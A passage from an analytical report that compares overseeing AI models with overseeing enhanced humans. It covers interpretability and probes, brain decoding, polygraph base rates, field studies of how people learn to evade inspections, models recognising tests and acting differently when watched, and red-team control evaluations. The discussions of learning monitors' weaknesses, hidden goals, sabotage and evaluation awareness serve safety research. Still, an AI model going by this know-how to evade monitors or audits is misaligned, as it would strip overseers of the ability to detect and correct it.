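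The neurons also helped reveal things that don't show in a model's behaviour. They helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that further training had put into some models. Shone and Dunlap also examined methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of them seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. Someone who only questioned such a model could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

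### How much of a model anyone can interpret

Researchers can see every calculation inside a neural network and still not know what the numbers mean or why they lead to a particular behaviour. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compares their position with that of neuroscientists, who know that firing neurons must somehow produce thoughts and decisions but can't explain how.

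For years the main obstacle seemed to be that one neuron could respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons wherever they don't interfere. If so, studying neurons one at a time would be nearly hopeless, so many researchers instead trained a second network to separate the concepts in the first.

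In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find the original evidence for superposition, estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if you count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Many apparent muddles can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

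The essay presents its claim as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on how many weak activations you include and what you count as one job. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fired for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a Gospel writer, and it added the name John both times. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

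They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. A plan to sabotage something would probably also involve many neurons, most of which also have innocent uses, rather than a single neuron for sabotage.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested how well AI agents could write short descriptions of neurons in one open model. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish text that would make the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in part of the network increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent, so its predictions at any moment depend mostly on relatively few neurons. Some neurons still responded to a mix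 of things.

These results came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measured 23 open models of different sizes while allowing the same 2.9 percent increase in error. Larger models needed more neurons for each word, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if each neuron is easy to understand, overseers have more neurons to read in the models they have most reason to worry about.

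Another method translates activations directly into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means the description carried more information about the activation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was in a test and didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

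Overseers need such tools more than they used to. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and for a while reading it was the easiest way to learn what a model was thinking. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic explained that this was becoming less reliable, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. According to his *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks towards work that could help with safety within 18 months, including monitoring activations. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These two leading groups now mainly use their partial understanding of networks to look for particular kinds of trouble.

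### Decoding words and pictures from brains

Neuroscientists don't have data this complete for the human brain. It has roughly 86 billion neurons, and any method of recording them must sacrifice some detail or some coverage. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain but measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag several seconds behind neural activity.

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues turned brain activity into running text. They trained a decoder on fMRI scans of people listening to stories, and it then produced rough paraphrases of new ones. In two further tests described in NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, the researchers could tell from the output which of five short stories participants were imagining telling, and the decoder gave general descriptions of what happened in silent films as participants watched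 them. The decoder worked only if participants cooperated during both training and use.

*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) went further by producing written descriptions of videos from the brain activity of people watching them. Six people watched short videos in an fMRI scanner, and a decoder learned to predict, from their brain activity, the numbers a language model computes from a caption of the same video. For a new video, a program started from a meaningless word and revised the text a hundred times, keeping changes that brought its numbers closer to those decoded from the brain. The final text identified the right video among 100 candidates about half the time, compared with 1 percent by chance. Word order also mattered, which suggests that the decoder had picked up who was doing what to whom and not only which objects were present. The method also produced descriptions of videos that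 people were remembering rather than watching.

Horikawa got results this good by averaging each person's brain activity over five repetitions of the same video or memory. If the noise in each repetition is independent, averaging five reduces it by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. This method needs a cooperative volunteer, and somebody who is deciding whether to betray her employer won't repeat that thought five times on request.

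Other scanners are fast enough to follow single words. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce, and electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings from 723 people who read or listened to a total of five million words. For each word, the decoder ranked 250 candidates. On the best data, the right word was among its top ten 37 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for guessing. When a listener heard "Sherlock Holmes sat up with a whistle", the decoder produced "Sherlock Holmes stretched up on the wall". Averaging eight predictions for the same word raised the score to nearly 80 percent in one set of recordings, so noise caused much of the difficulty.

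Decoders do better when the person is moving or trying to move. Researchers at Meta recorded people's brain activity while they typed sentences they had just memorised. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports on the first version of their system, Brain2Qwerty. In a study of 35 people, since published in *Nature Neuroscience*, it got 29 percent of characters wrong with MEG and 65 percent with EEG. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which used ten hours of recordings from each of nine people. It got 39 percent of words wrong on average. For the participant it decoded best, it got at most one word wrong in half of the sentences. Accuracy was still improving as the researchers added data. But people type deliberately, and an employer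 can already find out what somebody has typed by checking the computer.

Electrodes inside the brain come closer to reading private thought. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people whom motor neurone disease or a stroke had left unable to speak clearly or at all. Each had small arrays of electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement, including the movements of speech. They found that imagining saying a word produced a weaker version of the brain activity pattern produced by trying to say it. Two of the four silently said sentences shown on a screen, and a decoder with a vocabulary of 125,000 words turned their brain activity into text with a word error rate of 26 to 54 percent.

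Those participants were trying to be understood. To test whether the electrodes also picked up inner speech that nobody had asked for, Kunz and colleagues gave one woman a memory task. She saw three arrows, waited briefly, and then moved a joystick in those directions. During the wait, the researchers could partly decode the arrows from a speech area of her brain, presumably because she was saying something like "up, right, up" to herself. They could decode nothing reliably when she had only one arrow to remember or saw the same movements as a line drawing. In another task, two people counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.

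The researchers also tested the decoder on open-ended thoughts, for example by asking people to think about a favourite film quotation or to clear their minds. The decoder found more words when people thought about a quotation, but most of its output was gibberish. The researchers didn't publish the output because they couldn't tell whether it reflected the participants' thoughts. As of 2025, nobody had decoded complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

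### From words to intentions

Much of this could improve quickly. But even if a scanner could perfectly transcribe a person's inner speech within twenty years, an organisation might still not learn whether it can trust her. Two researchers could have identical transcripts that read "nobody would notice if the monitoring failed on a Sunday", when one is planning to exploit this and the other has the job of fixing it. People also imagine things they would never do and rehearse arguments they don't believe.

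Many intentions aren't in inner speech. If the first researcher made her plan in March and means to carry it out in November, she will spend most of the summer thinking about other things, such as her work and her children. During that time the plan probably exists mainly in the connections between her neurons, which none of these instruments record. A scan would detect it only if she happened to think about it in the scanner.

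A model can have the same kind of dormant plan. The model that reviews code honestly but would sabotage its successor may not represent that plan during a review, in which case a probe wouldn't detect it. The overseers do at least have the weights that store the disposition, though they can't yet read most dispositions directly from the weights. They can also run copies of the model in thousands of situations that might lead it to represent the plan, and record its activations in each.

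Labels are even harder to get for brains than for models. Every decoder described above learned from brain recordings paired with known facts, such as the video on the screen, the word in the sentence, or the key being pressed. Researchers have no such list of facts for intentions. They could ask volunteers to plan a pretend theft, but the volunteers would know it was pretend, much as a model told to lie may just be following instructions. Researchers can at least train a model to have a hidden goal and check whether their tools find it. They could not do this to a person, and it would take decades to find out how an enhanced child's character had turned out.

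Even good labels would have to come from the person whose thoughts are being read. A probe trained for one model works on every copy of it, but brains differ in shape and organisation. d'Ascoli and colleagues had to tune part of their decoder to each new person. The people in Meta's second study each typed for ten hours, and someone with something to hide might not put the same effort into her training sessions. Enhancement would also have changed people's brains, so they might differ from the volunteers' brains in ways that matter for decoding.

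Enhanced humans would also know when they were being scanned. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reports that the system needs a scanner the size of a room. Portable sensors are on the way, but a person will still notice a helmet. An overseer can therefore learn what a model was computing during its ordinary work by reading its activations, but can learn only what a researcher thinks while she knows she is being scanned.

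### The polygraph and rare dangers

Governments have been trying for decades to detect dishonest intentions with a much cruder instrument, the polygraph. It records breathing, sweating, and blood pressure or pulse while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers deception from stronger reactions to the important questions, without reading thoughts. A probe does roughly the same with activations, combining several measurements into a score and comparing the score with a threshold.

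The most careful assessment is *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, produced after a series of spy scandals. It found that the polygraph can distinguish liars from truthful people better than chance, though far from perfectly, when police are investigating a particular incident and the people they test have no training in beating it. The polygraph is probably somewhat less accurate in screening, where an employer tests everybody in case one of them is a spy, but the main problem with screening is that spies are so rare.

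Suppose 10 of 10,000 employees at security agencies are spies. The National Research Council assumed a generous accuracy index of 0.90 for the polygraph. Roughly, this means that a randomly chosen spy would have a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen honest employee 90 percent of the time. The agencies then have to decide how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure.

With a sensitive setting, about 1,600 people fail, including eight of the ten spies, so somebody who fails has only about one chance in 200 of being a spy. With a strict setting, about 40 innocent people and two spies fail, and the other eight spies pass. The agency can set the threshold anywhere in between, but reducing one kind of error increases the other.

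The share of spies before any test, here one in 1,000, is the base rate. Its effect is easiest to see if you express probabilities as odds. Odds of 1 to 999 are the same as a probability of one in 1,000, and Bayes' theorem gives

odds after a failed test = odds before × (share of spies who fail ÷ share of honest people who fail).

With the sensitive setting, 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of honest people fail the test, so a failure multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by 5. With the strict setting, 20 percent of spies and 0.4 percent of honest people fail, so a failure multiplies the odds by 50. With either setting, the probability that someone who fails is a spy also depends on how common spies are in the group tested.

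| Share who are dangerous before the test | Chance that someone is dangerous after failing the sensitive test | After failing the strict test | After passing the sensitive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 34% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 85% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 98% | 19% |

The bottom row is like a criminal investigation, where the police already have reason to suspect the people they test. Good results with suspects could lead an examiner to sincerely expect the polygraph to work just as well for screening.

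Nobody knows which row would apply to enhanced people. "Untrusted" means only that nobody has shown them to be well-intentioned. If their values were like everyone else's, the top rows would be about right, and nearly everyone who failed would be innocent. If a flaw in the enhancement technique had affected half of them, a failure would be strong evidence, but even someone who passed the sensitive test would have a 19 percent chance of being dangerous, which is far too high for a person with access to dangerous systems. So the organisation would need a fair idea of which row applies before it could learn much from the test.

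False alarms would also do more harm in a small group. Suppose an organisation has twenty enhanced researchers, all honest. About three would fail the sensitive test, and there is a 97 percent chance that at least one would. The National Research Council noted that wrongly accusing people does most harm when they are vital to security, as these researchers would be. It also warned that screening can lower morale and put good candidates off applying, and that people who pass may get more trust than the test justifies.

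A polygraph test that catches few spies may still deter some, particularly if they don't know how strict it is. The report suggests that an agency might reasonably choose a lenient setting for this reason. But deterrence depends on what people believe about the test. Anyone can read the report, and enhanced people would probably understand its statistics better than their examiners would.

The National Research Council stated that this arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy, so a brain scanner that was right as often as the polygraph would produce just as many false alarms. The arithmetic also applies to probes on AI models. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are deceptive. A probe that catches 80 percent of deceptive actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones would raise about 10,000 alarms, of which eight would be genuine. For half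 of the alarms to be genuine, the probe could flag only about eight honest actions in a million.

Overseers can handle false alarms about a model more easily than false alarms about employees. They can hold an action for a few seconds while another program checks it, and a wrongly flagged model has no career to lose. If a second check also caught 80 percent of deceptive actions and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones, and its errors were independent of the first probe's, only about 100 false alarms and six deceptive actions would remain, which a person could review in a day. A second check on 1,600 employees would mean 1,600 investigations. Repeating the polygraph would help much less than the calculation suggests, because somebody whose pulse races at any mention of spying will probably fail again.

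Mistakes by two probes aren't fully independent either. If both mistake the topic of deception for deception itself, they will both flag an agent that is helping someone write a crime novel, and every copy of that agent will trigger the same false alarms. The overseers can at least discover this by reviewing a few hundred alarms, and then retrain the probes on the examples the probes got wrong. Agencies that screen employees seldom learn which people they wrongly failed, let alone which they wrongly passed.

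### Implants that keep records

People whose abilities come from an implant would be an exception to some of this. A device that exchanges signals with the brain has to measure them, so it can also store them.

A man with motor neurone disease has already lived with such a record. He took part in the inner-speech study and uses his implant at home to talk and to work at his computer. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used it for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months with no researchers present, and communicated about 183,000 sentences. When he tried to say words shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99 percent of them right. The system saved his brain signals and used them to train later versions of the decoder, unless he switched on a "privacy mode" that stopped the recording.

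The researchers had a practical reason to keep the data. Brain signals drift from day to day, and the decoder stayed accurate partly because it kept learning from recent use. Makers of enhancement implants would probably have the same reason, so detailed records of their users' brains might exist even if nobody had set out to monitor anyone. As with saved activations, people could go back to these records later with better decoders. Copying the records would also be less conspicuous than a scan, because a user would know she had an implant but wouldn't feel somebody copying its files.

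The record would still cover very little of the brain. The man's implant has 256 electrodes, all in an area that controls speech, and each picks up at most a few neurons. Even a million electrodes recording one neuron each would cover only about one neuron in 86,000. Their location also matters. In the inner-speech study, some of the arrays a few centimetres from the best ones carried no usable information about words. An implant meant to improve memory or mathematical reasoning would sit wherever it best served that purpose, and its signals might reveal little about the user's loyalties.

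The record would also have gaps in time. The man used his system on 444 of 653 days, and he could turn off the recording whenever he liked. Kunz and colleagues gave inner speech stronger protection with a password. Their decoder ignored everything until the user silently said a chosen phrase, and it correctly detected whether she had said it 98.75 percent of the time. They also showed, using recorded data, that a decoder for attempted speech can learn to treat inner speech as silence. An employer that wanted a full record would need a device without these features, and whether it could lawfully insist on one depends more on rights than on engineering.

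Some implants might do part of a user's thinking, such as storing extra memories or running calculations. Overseers could save such an implant's contents and read them exactly, as they can with a model, and they would see every question the user's brain sent it. They might learn that at two in the morning she had asked for the layout of a building, but they would have to find out why in some other way.

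## How people learn about the monitoring they are under

An organisation that can't read its researchers' thoughts can still audit their files, review their work, or visit the laboratory without warning. But the researchers learn from every check. They find out that checks happen, then roughly when, and eventually what the inspectors look at and what they ignore. A check that catches 80% of violations in its first month may catch far fewer a year later, even if nobody has changed it, and an organisation that measured it only once would not notice the decline.

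Economists have studied how drunk drivers, fish sellers and nurses learn about the monitoring they are under. Their behaviour shows how quickly people without enhanced abilities adjust to inspection.

### How a driver learns

For *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2019), Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston worked with the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan on a campaign against drunk driving. They described a driver's learning as a bandit problem, in which a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts has to choose between playing the best one so far and trying others to learn more about them. For the driver, the machines are roads, and the payouts can change without notice because the police may start or stop checking a road.

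Each night he can drive drunk on one of three roads or abstain. His choice depends on three beliefs:

- λ, the chance of meeting a checkpoint on a particular road while the campaign is running
- π, the chance that the campaign is running at all
- η, the chance that a running campaign will end after tonight

If a drunken trip is worth d to him and meeting a checkpoint costs him c, the trip has an expected value of

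d − πλc.

He compares the roads and takes the best option, with some allowance for his mood that night and for anything he might learn.

A driver who meets a checkpoint knows that the campaign is running, so π for the next night is 1 − η. He also raises λ for that road, by less if he held his earlier opinion more firmly. The equations represent that opinion as a count of imaginary trips, α with a checkpoint and β without, so that λ = α/(α + β). One real checkpoint raises λ to (α + 1)/(α + β + 1). A driver with α = 1 and β = 9 goes from 10 percent to 18 percent. A driver with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9 also starts at 10 percent, but he goes to 55 percent because his opinion rests on the equivalent of one trip instead of ten.

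If he later takes the same road and sees no police, he lowers λ. He also lowers π, because an empty road is what he would expect if the campaign had ended:

new π = (1 − η) × π(1 − λ) ÷ [π(1 − λ) + (1 − π)].

With π at 80 percent, λ at 50 percent and η at 10 percent, one quiet trip lowers π to 60 percent. After a few more, he may go back to his old habits. If he stays at home, he learns nothing about the roads, though he slowly becomes less sure that the campaign is still on.

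Duflo and colleagues inferred drivers' initial beliefs from arrests and accidents. Drivers seem to have expected a campaign to last about three days. They were so unsure about the most popular road that a single checkpoint persuaded them the police would be there almost every night. They thought checks on the least popular road were extremely unlikely until they encountered one. They had almost nothing to gain from deliberate experiments, because the penalty for getting caught far outweighed the benefit of the information, so they learned from trips they wanted to make anyway.

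### Checkpoints in Rajasthan

Before the campaign, there were almost no checkpoints for drivers to learn about. Even during the campaign, surveyors who visited police stations outside the campaign on 925 nights saw officers running a checkpoint on only seven of those nights. The researchers randomly assigned stations to hold no checkpoints or to hold them on one, two or three evenings a week. Some stations always used the place where the local chief expected to catch the most drunk drivers, while others moved at random among the three places he thought best. The main round, in 2011, covered 183 stations.

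Across all the stations with checkpoints, night accidents fell by 17 percent and night deaths by 25 percent, measured over the campaign and the 90 days after it. Where the police rotated checkpoints, accidents fell by 29 percent and deaths by 30 percent. Fixed checkpoints had no statistically significant effect on either. The difference between the two methods was significant for accidents but not for deaths. The paper's abstract gives the 17 and 25 percent figures as the effect of rotating checkpoints alone, but its detailed results show the larger reductions for those. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary from the research network involved in the trial, matches the detailed results.

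The arrests suggest why. At fixed checkpoints, the police caught fewer drunk drivers per night as the number of past checks grew. At rotating checkpoints the number did not fall, even though two of the three locations were thought to be worse for catching people. With two or more checks a week, the fixed location lost its advantage within the first two weeks. Some drivers seem to have adapted to the rotating checks too, since daytime accidents rose by nearly 10 percent at those stations. J-PAL suggests that determined drinkers had started drinking earlier in the day.

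Slow learning can also help the police. After the campaign, officers held one last checkpoint at each station's second-best location. Stations that had taken part in the campaign caught 67 percent fewer drunk drivers than stations that hadn't. At the observed rate of recovery, the effect would have taken about 91 days to disappear. Drivers couldn't tell right away that the campaign was over. Fewer people drove drunk even at second locations that the police had never checked before, so drivers had apparently generalised from one road to another.

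Duflo and colleagues used their estimates to simulate the best way for a station to use 20 checkpoints over 90 days. The best strategy changed completely depending on what drivers believed at the start.

| Drivers' beliefs at the start | Best length of campaign | Share of checkpoints on the most popular road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Rajasthan | 82 days | 35% | 36% |
| As in Rajasthan, but police announce the start | 77 days | 20% | 46% |
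| Accurate | 21 days | 75% | 90% |
| Accurate, and police announce the start | More than 31 days | Hardly matters, if every road has some | About 100% |

The lower rows go far beyond what the researchers observed, and all four rows assume that the police hold every planned checkpoint, when they actually held about 63 percent. The equations also fit the arrests better than the accidents, and in one comparison they failed to reproduce the advantage of rotating checkpoints. But the reasoning behind the table makes sense. Surprise is most useful while drivers underestimate their chance of being stopped. Once they know the true chance, that knowledge deters them from driving drunk if the chance is high enough.

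An organisation with a very strong safeguard might do well to explain it fully to its enhanced researchers. It would then rely on deterrence, and would learn little about the people it deterred.

### Fish inspections in Chile

The drivers mainly had to learn where the police were. People can also learn how to get through an inspection, and a trial in Chile was designed to separate these two kinds of learning. Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September while it breeds. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022, *Slippery Fish*) persuaded the fisheries authority to randomly vary its inspections of street-market vendors during the 2015 ban. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

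An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of learning interact. A vendor would make $10 a day from illegal hake and faces a $100 fine. If she thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an inspection, selling openly is worth 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −$10, so she doesn't sell. After several inspections, she works out a way of selling that avoids the fine in 80 percent of inspections but costs her $2 a day in lost business. Selling is now worth 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 − 2 = $4. If the authority inspects more often, she might raise her estimate to 30 percent but get better at avoiding the fine, say to 90 percent. Selling is then worth 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 − 2 = $5, so the extra inspections have made the illegal trade more attractive.

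The researchers sent trained shoppers to try to buy hake from vendors who didn't know they were part of a study. The shoppers' reports covered 106 groups of vendors, of which 83 were due for inspections. Where the authority inspected stalls but didn't run a publicity campaign against buying hake, the share of stalls openly selling it fell by 17.8 percentage points more than in the comparison markets. When the researchers also counted fish that vendors hid or passed off as legal stock, the fall was 13 points and no longer statistically significant, so an authority that checked only the fish on display would have overestimated its success.

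Results for the different schedules, counting all hake, were as follows.

| Schedule | Fall in the share of stalls selling hake, beyond the fall in comparison markets | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 6.0 points | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable | 19.2 points | $4.51 |
| Twice a week | 7.0 points | $17.79 |
| Once a week | 16.2 points | $4.13 |

The evidence for a difference between predictable and unpredictable inspections is fairly solid (p = 0.036). Vendors moved between markets during the week, so when the schedule was predictable they could sell in the markets that inspectors didn't visit. They also got better at avoiding fines, and after a fourth visit, practically every vendor who still sold hake did so in a way meant to avoid the fine.

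The result for frequency is much weaker. If frequency made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance more than a quarter of the time (p = 0.28). In Rajasthan, rotating checkpoints reduced accidents more when they were more frequent. The argument for checking less often therefore rests mainly on theory. An earlier version of the Chilean paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019), sets out that theory. In 1989 the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that random audits work better than a fixed rule when audits are costly and people can hide what they do. In 2016 Deniz Okat argued that an auditor may deter more fraud with fewer audits, because people who face the same method many times learn its weaknesses.

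Even in theory, this advantage is temporary. According to the 2022 version, more frequent inspections deter vendors more in the long run, once they have learned all they are going to learn. The trial lasted one month. Unpredictability may also fail when an authority has very few inspectors, because spreading them evenly can leave the risk in every market too low to deter anyone. The authority would then do better to concentrate on one market.

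### Nurses and their managers

In a third study, often cited as a case of people learning to beat a monitoring system, most of the learning was done by the superiors of the people being monitored. Nurses at village health centres in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan, were absent more than half the time. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) evaluated a scheme in which nurses stamped a register three times a day on certain days of the week. A nurse absent for more than half of those days in a month would lose pay, and the government would suspend her if it happened in a second month.

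At centres with one nurse, the monitored day was Monday. Unannounced visits over the first six months found the nurse at work on 59 percent of Mondays, compared with 30 percent at centres without the scheme. Over the next eight months the figure was 43 percent in both groups. Eighteen months after the scheme began, it had no effect.

The nurses at these centres knew which day was monitored, because the district had ordered every nurse to be at her centre on Mondays. This did not ruin the scheme. At first, the monitored nurses even came in more often than the others on the remaining days of the week. The scheme failed mainly because the local health administration accepted more and more "exempt days", when a nurse was supposedly working elsewhere. Some nurses also contributed to the failure, and recording machines began to break suspiciously often. But Banerjee and colleagues concluded that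 officials under pressure from the nurses had found it easier to let the penalties lapse quietly than to abolish them. The official records showed nurses present on fewer days but no rise in absences, because the other days were recorded as exempt days or machine faults. Only the unannounced visits showed how often nurses were really at work.

The same thing could easily happen in an organisation with enhanced researchers. Its managers would depend on a few irreplaceable people, and each exemption from a tedious check would look reasonable by itself. The researchers wouldn't need to evade the checks if they could get their managers to stop enforcing them. Someone who doesn't report to those managers would have to keep testing whether the checks still worked.

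### Making checks harder to learn

Intelligence does little to help a person predict audits that are scheduled at random. Suppose that each morning a computer randomly decides whether to audit a researcher that day, with a 10 percent chance of an audit, and she can't see the result. She can learn the probability from past audits, but not the date of the next one, because each decision is independent of the earlier ones. A schedule that a manager invents is much less secure, since people who try to be random tend to avoid repeats and leave other patterns. Preparations can also give an audit away, for example if the same visitor always books a room the day before.

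But random timing protects much better against habits than against single acts. If each day has a 10 percent chance of an audit, someone who breaks the rules on k days has a 1 − 0.9^k chance of being audited on at least one of them. That is 88 percent for 20 days and 10 percent for one day. Occasional checks work on drunk driving and illegal fish sales because these are small offences that people repeat many times. A person who waits years to do one very harmful thing has a 90 percent chance of choosing a day without an audit. For acts like that, an organisation needs a check that happens every time, such as requiring a second person's approval, and everyone will know about that check.

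Randomising the date also does nothing to hide the method. If audits cover files but not conversations, she will find this out after a few of them, whatever their dates. The overseers can slow her down by auditing less often, but they would miss more between audits. If four encounters are enough to learn a method's weaknesses, as they roughly were in Chile, the method would stay useful for a month with weekly audits and four months with monthly ones. The overseers can also change what they examine, so that what she has learned may no longer apply.

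Making monitoring less predictable has drawbacks. In Chile, unpredictable inspections cost less per fish saved than predictable ones, but about 10 percent more overall, because inspectors had to be available for longer periods. Rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan meant sending officers to places with less traffic. Changing methods probably costs even more, because somebody has to design and test each new one. Staff also make more mistakes with unfamiliar procedures, and results from different methods are hard to compare over time.

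### Whether enhanced people would learn faster

Fish vendors needed four visits to learn how they were being monitored, and enhanced researchers might need only one. This is an inference, because neither trial measured ability. The finding that people of high general ability gain more from retaking tests gives it some indirect support. People who reason better should also learn more from each encounter. They might work out from one audit what its designers were worried about, and use the number of auditors to estimate how often audits could happen.

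On the other hand, ordinary drivers already learned about the most popular road from one checkpoint, which leaves little room for greater intelligence to help. Their learning was limited by how seldom they met the police, and greater intelligence doesn't produce more encounters, though it might make people more willing to seek them out. Drivers gained almost nothing from experimenting, but someone with a plan lasting years would have longer to use what she learned, and so more reason to experiment.

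Enhanced researchers could also learn from one another. Duflo and colleagues found no sign that news of checkpoints spread quickly among drivers, and a version of their model in which drivers shared everything fitted the arrest data much worse. There were hints of such sharing in Chile, where about 4 percent of vendors in uninspected markets within ten kilometres of an inspected one had taken up evasive selling, and none had in markets further away. Twenty researchers in one building would have far more chances to talk than vendors in separate markets. If the overseers audit each researcher once a month and the researchers compare notes, the group experiences twenty audits a month and reaches its fourth in about six days.

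### AI models that recognise tests

An AI model without persistent memory doesn't learn from one check to the next, but it may have learned about checks before deployment. Researchers publish detailed accounts of how they test models, and developers train later models on text that may include those accounts. Training can also shape a model's behaviour without any such account. If developers penalise every deceptive answer that a monitor catches, training favours honest answers, as intended, but also kinds of deception that the monitor misses. A model could develop a habit of avoiding the monitor without representing it at all, unlike the drivers who changed roads, who knew they were avoiding the police.

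A model may also recognise a test from its contents, without remembering earlier tests, for instance because the files are too tidy or the temptation too convenient. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, observed substantial awareness of this kind in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation while taking part in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on a later model, uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. It lists evaluation awareness as one of the reasons why an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. The news site Transformer reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra seemed to behave differently when it suspected that someone was watching.

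Better test results can therefore be ambiguous. METR warned that it might worry more about future models if they misbehaved much less often, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that tests before release can't settle the question, and that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems. The nurses' records could mislead similarly, since recorded absences stayed level while real ones rose.

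Developers have one advantage over employers, because they can partly control when a model learns about its monitoring. They can keep a test out of the training data, or train with one monitor and reserve another only for measurement. They can also keep the old version of a model, give both versions the same test, and see whether the latest training changed how often the model recognises the test.

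The advantage is smaller for agents that keep notes between sessions. Even without notes, if a model learns about a weakness in an audit during training, every copy knows about it from the first day, whereas a human researcher who discovers the weakness has to tell her colleagues before they can use it.

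## Testing safeguards when nobody can play the enhanced person

An organisation that audits at random and keeps its methods secret may still not know whether its audits would stop a determined adversary. It can test them by asking somebody to play the adversary. This works unusually well for AI models, because testers can decide how the model behaves. They have no such control over an enhanced person, and anyone they ask to imitate her may do it badly.

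### How a control evaluation works

A control evaluation tests safeguards by letting a red team, testers who play the adversary, decide how the untrusted model behaves. Suppose a company wants a model to write software, and plans to check the work with a second program and have a person review anything suspicious. The red team takes the same model and tries to make it do as much damage as possible despite these checks. They choose a policy for how it behaves, run it many times, measure the damage, and look for a more damaging policy. The company then improves its safeguards, and the red team starts again.

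Write D(π) for the average damage when the model follows policy π with the safeguards in place. The red team tries policies π₁ to πₖ and reports the largest result. The model also has a policy of its own, π*, which nobody knows. The company would like to conclude that

D(π*) ≤ the largest of D(π₁), …, D(πₖ).

If the red team's worst policy causes serious harm in 2 percent of runs, the model's own policy should cause it in no more than 2 percent, allowing for chance. This limit also holds if the model is benign, so the company doesn't need to know the model's goals.

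This reasoning requires that the testers can make the actual model act as they choose, so that the test includes everything it can do. The strategies they choose must also be at least as good as any the model would devise itself.

Developers can largely make a model act as they choose by instructing a copy or training it further. But if the copy holds back some of its ability, the test will make the safeguards look more effective than they are. The red team will also find it harder to match the model's ingenuity as models improve, although it can use the model itself to help plan.

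The two conditions matter only when a safeguard passes, because how far we can trust a pass depends on how good the testers were. If the red team gets past the safeguard, they have found a flaw in it, however clumsy they were.

### Who could play an enhanced person

Testers can't load a policy into an enhanced researcher. She might agree to follow their script, but less able people would have devised the plan, and she could choose how hard to try. Testers therefore need someone else to play her.

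Suppose an ordinary colleague stands in for an enhanced researcher and spends two weeks trying to get a secret file out of the laboratory. He doesn't know what she has learned in ten years on the project, or which colleagues would do her a favour without asking why. He also has no grievance or cause to make him want to succeed as much as she might. His plan has to fit into two weeks, while hers could take years. He may also take risks she would avoid, because she could go to prison if the guards caught her and he wouldn't. The exercise could therefore exaggerate some dangers and miss others.

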